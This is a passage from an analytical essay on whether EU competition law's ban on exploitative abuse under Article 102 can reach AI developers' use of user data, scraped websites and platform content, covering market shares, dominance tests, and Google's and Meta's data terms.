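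The Commission opened its own case and on 9 June 2026 ordered Meta to restore free access. It wanted to protect the growing market for general-purpose AI assistants while smaller firms could still challenge the large ones, according to the European Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026). Both authorities considered Meta dominant in messaging apps, but neither named a dominant firm among the assistants in its announcement.

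OpenAI is the only plausible candidate for dominance, and its measured share depends heavily on whether one counts users or sessions. Sensor Tower (2026), which tracks the use of apps and websites, found that ChatGPT's share of users fell below 50% for the first time in March 2026. By the end of May it was 46.4%, against 27.7% for Google's Gemini and 10.3% for Anthropic's Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 81% of sessions on six leading chatbots in September, and that no rival reached 10%. A session is one visit to the website or one use of the app, so a person who opens ChatGPT ten times a day counts ten times.

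In *AKZO* (1991), the Court of Justice treated a market share of 50% as evidence of dominance except in unusual circumstances. The Commission's new guidelines say dominance is unlikely below about 40%. ChatGPT's share is between these thresholds if an authority counts users, and far above both if it counts sessions.

The Bundeskartellamt gave most weight to daily use in the Facebook case, which would favour counting sessions here. Sensor Tower put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users in May and Gemini at 662 million. Dividing Graphite's session counts by these figures gives roughly 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user and fewer than 12 for each Gemini user. These estimates are rough because the figures come from different firms and months, but the gap is too wide to be explained by differences in measurement. Many Gemini users apparently seldom open it.

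OpenAI could answer that Graphite left out Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and the AI answers in Google's search results. One person may use an AI Overview to look up a tax rule just as another would use ChatGPT. If an authority put these services in the same market as ChatGPT, OpenAI's share would fall, perhaps by a lot. The published shares are also worldwide, but the Commission would need figures for Europe.

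High shares matter less if users can easily leave. The data firm Apptopia estimates that one in five AI users has more than one app (Fortune, 2026). The rest could add a second in a minute and use it at once, whereas a second messaging app is useless until one's friends join. Zheng (2025), in *Antitrust in artificial intelligence infrastructure*, finds network effects much weaker in AI than on platforms, because a ChatGPT user gains little directly when others join. Claude's share of American users more than tripled, according to Sensor Tower, which would have been very hard for a new social network.

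The Italian authority thought that people could become locked in to Meta AI because its answers grow more useful as it draws on what they have told it. Radsch (2026), in *Layered Data, Layered Power*, distinguishes this kind of learning, which makes it harder for a person to switch, from using one person's data to improve the service for everybody, which makes it harder for a rival to match the product. Dominance is more likely where both occur. An authority would need evidence of both for ChatGPT, and the growth of Gemini and Claude suggests that neither has been decisive so far.

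Developers also sell the models themselves to other businesses, which forms another market. In *General-Purpose AI Models as Essential Inputs in Downstream Markets* (2024), Zapata Sevilla cited the argument of the economists Vipra and Korinek that the most capable models form a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several, because training costs are enormous and serving one more customer costs comparatively little. Two years later, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google compete closely to offer the most capable models, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. These costs may still push the market towards one firm, but it is hard to call any developer dominant in models today.

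Article 102 also covers dominance that several firms hold together. An authority would have to show that the leading developers behave as one in the market, for example by tacitly refusing to pay for data. That theory is unpromising because the developers often undercut and overtake each other, and some sign licences that others decline.

### Power from other markets

Article 102 can apply to Google and Meta even if they do not dominate AI. In *Tetra Pak II* (1996) the Court of Justice accepted that a firm dominant in one market can commit an abuse in a neighbouring market if the two markets are closely linked. The Italian case against Meta follows this pattern. Wolters Kluwer's *The Italian Competition Authority Imposes Interim Measures* reports that the authority stressed Meta's exclusive access to an enormous user base at a moment of "unrepeatable" opportunities to train AI models. The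 Commission reasoned similarly in July 2026, when it ordered Google under the DMA to open Android to rival assistants. Hausfeld's *Reaching tipping point* quotes the Commission's view that Gemini is "uniquely placed to become the leading AI offering on mobile devices".

These are theories of exclusion, and they only partly support an exploitation case. Exploitation depends on whether people must accept the use of their data for AI to keep something they rely on. Italian WhatsApp users could not remove Meta's assistant in 2025, but they could ignore it and go on messaging, so Meta took only the data they typed into it. If Meta had made the assistant read every message to a business, for instance, the same dominance in messaging would have supported a much stronger exploitation case.

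X, which shares its users' posts with xAI, is a weaker source of market power. The Bundeskartellamt did not count it as a competitor of Facebook in 2019, when it was still called Twitter, and in October 2024 the Commission declined to designate it as a gatekeeper because it was not an important gateway between businesses and users. An authority would have to define a narrow market, such as public real-time discussion, to find X dominant. There is some support for such a market, since journalists and politicians who left X often complained that their audience did not follow, but it would invite the criticism that the Bundeskartellamt received when it left Instagram out of Facebook's market.

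A developer might also be dominant as a buyer of content. Buyer power normally means that a supplier has few other customers, like a dairy farmer with one creamery nearby. A large newspaper that dislikes OpenAI's offer can try Google, Meta or Amazon, so it doesn't depend on any single developer. Small publishers usually get no offer, because developers of any size can train a model without any one small publisher's content. The buyer's main advantage is that it can often take the material without buying it, which depends on copyright law and technical defences rather than the buyer's size.

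### What Google, Meta and the chatbot developers impose

Google's use of search pages is the closest fit to the existing case law. Until June 2026, a site that wanted to stay out of the AI answers had to give up its extracts or its place in search. Either loss was harmful because Google dominates search, so an authority can link the conduct to Google's dominance without settling the dispute over causation. Google's best defence on fairness is that AI answers have become part of search, but it built separate controls quickly, which weakens that defence.

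The period since June is harder to judge. A newspaper can now opt out, though it gains almost nothing by doing so alone. This is mainly because facts are free to use and other publishers stay in, and Google's terms cause neither. An authority could argue that an opt-out with no benefit gives publishers no real choice, but it would do better to build its case on the years before the opt-out and treat the present as a question about remedies.

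Meta's use of posts for training differs from the 2019 Facebook case because European users can object and keep their accounts. But silence still counts as agreement, including for posts that people wrote ten or fifteen years earlier. Those users cannot go back and bargain, and the archive Meta wants to use is part of what ties them to the company. The Cologne court itself held that they could not have expected their posts to be used for training.

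An authority in Germany would nonetheless struggle to use the GDPR as its standard, since the Cologne judges accepted Meta's legal basis. It could try the test from *BRT v SABAM* and ask whether Facebook needs to train a general-purpose model to run a social network. Facebook ran one for nearly twenty years without doing so. Meta would answer that the term is easy to refuse, which is a good answer for users who saw the notice but not for people whom others mention or photograph. Those people are hardly Meta's trading partners, though, and data-protection law suits their complaint better. Outside Europe, an authority would have a stronger case, because Meta offered no general opt-out there at the end of 2025.

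The evidence on whether developers need to train on users' chats is unfavourable to them. Anthropic competed with OpenAI at the top of the field while generally leaving consumers' conversations out of training, and both companies exempt business customers from training by default. Training on private chats is therefore not indispensable to offering a good chatbot, although the chats presumably have some value, since Anthropic changed its policy in 2025.

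But an authority also has to show that the developer imposed the condition, and the case probably fails here because a person who turns the switch off keeps the same service. The link to dominance is also weak. Anthropic adopted the default when it had far fewer users than ChatGPT, which suggests that a developer can do so without market power. An authority could use the Federal Court of Justice's argument that smaller firms' terms are no guide because those firms copy the dominant one, but that argument depended on a firm with Facebook's share and users who could not leave.

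The answer would change if OpenAI let only paying users refuse the use of their data, or deleted the saved history of anyone who refused. Free users would have to buy a subscription or lose their saved history, which might include a year of work notes, in order to refuse. It would then matter a great deal whether ChatGPT has 46% or 81% of the market.

### Is scraping a trading condition?

Article 102(a) prohibits "directly or indirectly imposing" unfair prices or trading conditions. When a developer copies a site it has never dealt with, it is hard to identify what it has imposed or what trade took place. Suppose the ferry operator sends someone round the island to copy the recipes pinned to a public noticeboard. The cooks may well be annoyed, but the operator has not made them agree to anything, and any visitor could have copied the same recipes.

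A content owner could argue that the developer buys its content at a price of zero, which would be an unfair purchase price, but a purchase requires something the seller can withhold. If the developer needed permission under copyright law and did not get it, it has infringed copyright, and the owner can sue without proving dominance. If an exception allows the copying, as the EU's text and data mining exception may for sites that have not opted out, the owner has no right over that copying to sell, so there is no purchase price to assess.

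The doctrine fits Google's conduct in France in 2019, when publishers had a right to refuse permission and most gave it for free, but a scraper that never asks does not put publishers in that position.

The word "indirectly" offers another route. In the Apple decision, the unfair term was in a contract with app developers but harmed listeners, so the victim need not be a party to the contract. A website owner, however, cannot point to any agreement between the scraper and anyone else that requires the copying. Judge Mehta's objection that the American publishers had an expectation but no agreement would therefore still apply, though with less force.

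An authority could also avoid relying on the phrase "trading conditions". The Court of Justice held in *Continental Can* that the examples in Article 102 are not a complete list, and in *AstraZeneca* the abuse was misleading patent offices, with which the company had no contract to exploit. This removes the textual obstacle, but the authority would still have to explain how the firm used its dominance. Dominance does not make scraping possible, since a student with a rented server can scrape the same pages as OpenAI, and it does not prevent a site from blocking the scraper.

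The most promising argument is that a developer's robots.txt instructions amount to a unilateral condition, because the developer takes the pages unless the owner objects in the prescribed form. On this view, owners who have never heard of robots.txt are in much the same position as Facebook users who missed Meta's notice. But refusing this way takes little effort and loses the site no readers, and the method doesn't vary with the developer's market power. If the crawler ignores the file, the developer is breaking its own stated policy, which is a different complaint.

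So scraping a site without having any dealings with it most likely falls outside the ban, whoever does it. It could fall within the ban if the developer gained control over something the site needs. Chatbots already send readers to websites, and a site that blocked OpenAI's search crawler would lose the readers ChatGPT sends it. OpenAI uses separate crawlers for training and search, so for now a site can block one and allow the other. If OpenAI came to supply a large share of the web's readers and merged the two crawlers, it would be doing what Google did before June 2026.

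### The argument for extending the doctrine

Gorecka (2026), in *Article 102 TFEU and privacy harms in generative AI*, argues that a dominant firm's extraction and use of personal data for generative AI can, in certain circumstances, amount to unfair trading conditions. The paper argues that competition law should count privacy harms where they affect market structure or the competitive process, but should not absorb data-protection law. Privacy infringements can reinforce a firm's power, which lets it commit more of them.

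That condition lets competition authorities separate their cases from those that belong to privacy regulators. It also brings the theory close to that of Germany's Federal Court of Justice and leaves the same gap, because the owner of a dominant chatbot could collect more data from its users than it needed and escape liability if it gained no advantage over its rivals. The Commission's decision against Apple, under which harm to consumers is enough, would cover that case more easily.

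Much then depends on whether chats and posts strengthen a developer. A subgroup of the DMA's High-Level Group, which brings together European competition, data-protection and other regulators, thinks they do. According to PPC Land, the subgroup's paper called data from users' interactions "key to ensure contestability", that is, to keep the market open to challengers. The paper added that gatekeepers do not share such data, and that exclusive partnerships combined with exclusive data could create an advantage rivals cannot match. Zheng is more sceptical, arguing that usage data do improve a model but that the main source of gains in quality is large volumes of training data generally.

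Anthropic's record supports Zheng, at least up to 2025. The regulators' view may hold better in the future, as developers exhaust the easily available text and rely more on examples of people correcting, rejecting and accepting a model's work. No published figures show how much a given number of chats improves a model. The developers could produce them, and an authority that opened a case would have the power to demand them.

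Radsch argues that authorities miss the advantage because they examine one market at a time. A firm like Google combines data that its users produce, data that it licenses or scrapes, and synthetic data that its models generate. Google has more than 500 million users on each of fifteen services and can use what it learns on one to improve another. Each data source might look replaceable on its own, but the combination is not. Radsch also stresses the power to decide who else may use the data, as when X restricted access to its posts and YouTube barred rivals from training on its videos.

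Radsch's account describes Google and Meta well, but it is hard to turn into an exploitation case. Article 102 requires a dominant position in a defined market and unfair treatment of a person or business in that market. An authority could use the account to explain why a data term matters, for example by showing that a YouTube creator's video also helps Google in search and in chatbots, but it would still have to define a market. Germany's section 19a and the DMA are better tools for dealing with firms that have power across several markets.

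The strongest practical argument for extension is that the doctrine covers people whom other laws leave out. Data-protection law protects individuals, so it does not help a company when a developer trains a model on its manuals or product reviews. Copyright does not protect facts and may not protect a one-line forum post. Article 102 has no such gaps, but it applies only if the firm is dominant and the person deals with it, which excludes most of the people whose work developers scraped.

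### Vagueness, duplication and delay

Critics of the doctrine can fairly ask what a dominant developer must do to comply. The Court of Justice has not decided, for Article 102, whether training on user data by default is necessary, how prominent the switch to turn it off must be, or whether a paid plan without training is a fair alternative or a penalty. *Excessive Data Collection as an Exploitative Abuse Under EU Competition Law* attributes the Commission's preference for exclusion cases to the high burden of proof and to concern about regulating markets. Both difficulties would be especially serious in a market this young.

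A GDPR breach is useful evidence of abuse only if lawyers can agree that it occurred, so the GDPR is less help here than it was against Facebook. In *Statutory Obsolescence in the Age of Innovation*, G'sell (2025) finds that the regulation's core rules on lawful processing, accuracy and erasure are difficult or even impossible to apply to generative AI, which leaves the law uncertain. Courts in Cologne and Schleswig, for example, disagreed about the same training within three months.

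A defender of the doctrine would reply that much of the vagueness disappears if authorities only require separation, meaning that a dominant firm must let people refuse the AI use of their data and keep the service they came for. The German, Indian and British measures have this in common, and an authority can require it without deciding what data are worth or how a privacy notice should read. Developers already offer this choice for chats, so the rule is evidently clear enough to follow. But it would not address complaints about defaults and payment, which are the complaints people have about chatbots.

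The charge of duplication is stronger for personal data than for publishers. *Generative AI and data protection* reports that Italy's data-protection authority temporarily banned ChatGPT and later found that OpenAI had violated the GDPR, and that Poland's authority was also investigating. Neither authority needed to define a market. If the only objection is that a developer used personal data without a legal basis, a competition case would add years of argument about dominance and reach fewer firms.

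Competition law adds to privacy and copyright law when the problem is dependence on a dominant firm. A privacy regulator can consider dominance when deciding whether consent was free. It can't help a publisher whose articles contain no personal data, or require Google to keep ranking a site that refuses the use of its content. Copyright law gives that publisher a right to refuse, but Google could make refusing ruinous without infringing any copyright. Competition law therefore overlaps least with the other two in the Google case, where the doctrine is also strongest.

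Delay is the most serious practical objection. The German Facebook case took more than eight and a half years, while ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in three years. By the time a court confirmed that a developer had abused its position, the developer would have replaced the model many times.

Interim measures are the usual answer, and the Commission's order on WhatsApp came less than eight months after Meta changed its terms. MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the order can last up to three years while the investigation continues. But Hausfeld notes that this was only the second time the Commission had used the power since 2004. The legal test would also be a problem, because the Commission must show a risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition. Harm to users who lose control of their data, or to creators who must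 license their videos, does not necessarily damage competition. The French authority has a broader test and has been able to protect publishers directly, so complainants with an exploitation case may do better with a national authority.

Even fast measures cannot remove the delay built into the doctrine. Zapata Sevilla follows the competition scholar Nicolas Petit in urging authorities to limit monopoly profits in markets that have tipped and to intervene sparingly in those that have not. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, concludes by contrast that authorities acted too late on earlier technologies. But an authority that shares her view still cannot use the ban on exploitation until a firm is dominant. A developer can gather data on harsh terms while it competes for the lead, and Article 102 will apply to those terms only after it gains dominance.

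### Which developers gain when a source of data closes

A common worry is that enforcement would protect the leaders, who already hold the data, from newcomers who need it. It depends on whom the rule binds. Suppose an established developer holds 10 units of conversation data, a smaller rival holds 2, and each could collect 2 more a year. After five years they would hold:

| Rule | Established developer | Smaller rival | Established developer's lead |
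|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 20 | 12 | 1.7 times as much |
| Neither may collect more | 10 | 2 | 5 times as much |
| Only the established developer must stop | 10 | 12 | None |

Because Article 102 binds only dominant firms, a ban under it lets a rival overtake the dominant firm, whereas a general ban preserves the dominant firm's lead at its widest. The doctrine therefore would not burden small developers, as some complain, at least in direct costs.

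In practice, the rival has fewer users and collects data more slowly than the example assumes. If it gathered only 0.4 units a year for every 2 the leader gathered, the leader would have five times as much data with or without a general ban. Old conversations also lose value as products and habits change, and the tenth unit of data probably improves a model less than the second. For all three reasons, a ban would matter less than the table implies.

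Requiring consent has a different effect from a ban. If a tenth of users agreed, ChatGPT would still have about 110 million people's chats to train on, while Claude, with 245 million users, would have fewer than 25 million. The ratio between them would not change, but a small developer might be left with too few chats to learn anything useful about rare tasks. A rule that applied to every developer, as the GDPR does, could therefore help the largest, whereas the same rule imposed only on a dominant firm would not.

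Separating Google's AI from its search crawler is the clearest case of enforcement that would narrow a developer's lead. Google would lose an advantage that no rival has and, like OpenAI, would have to persuade publishers to give it access. Stopping Meta from training on posts would also remove a source that competitors cannot use. Meta would lose ground to Google, which would still have YouTube, and to xAI, which would still have X. An authority that acted against only one platform would favor some large firms over others as much as it helped small ones.

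Closing the open web would be the worst outcome for newcomers. Developers that scraped it years ago would keep what their models had learned, Google and Meta could use data from their own platforms, and the richest developers could buy licences. A licensing bill of €50 million a year would take 0.5% of a developer's revenue if it brought in €10 billion, but all of it if it brought in €50 million. Universities and the makers of open-weight models, who put some pressure on the leaders' prices, would be among the first to suffer.

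Website owners have begun restricting access to their content without being required to by competition law. Radsch describes platforms that prohibit scraping so that they can keep their data or sell it, as Reddit has sold its data to Google and OpenAI. These deals pay the platform for what its users wrote, and the users generally get nothing. An authority that wanted to protect both contributors and new AI developers would have to examine the platforms that sell the data as well as the developers that buy it, including whether Reddit is dominant and whether its users could refuse such sales.
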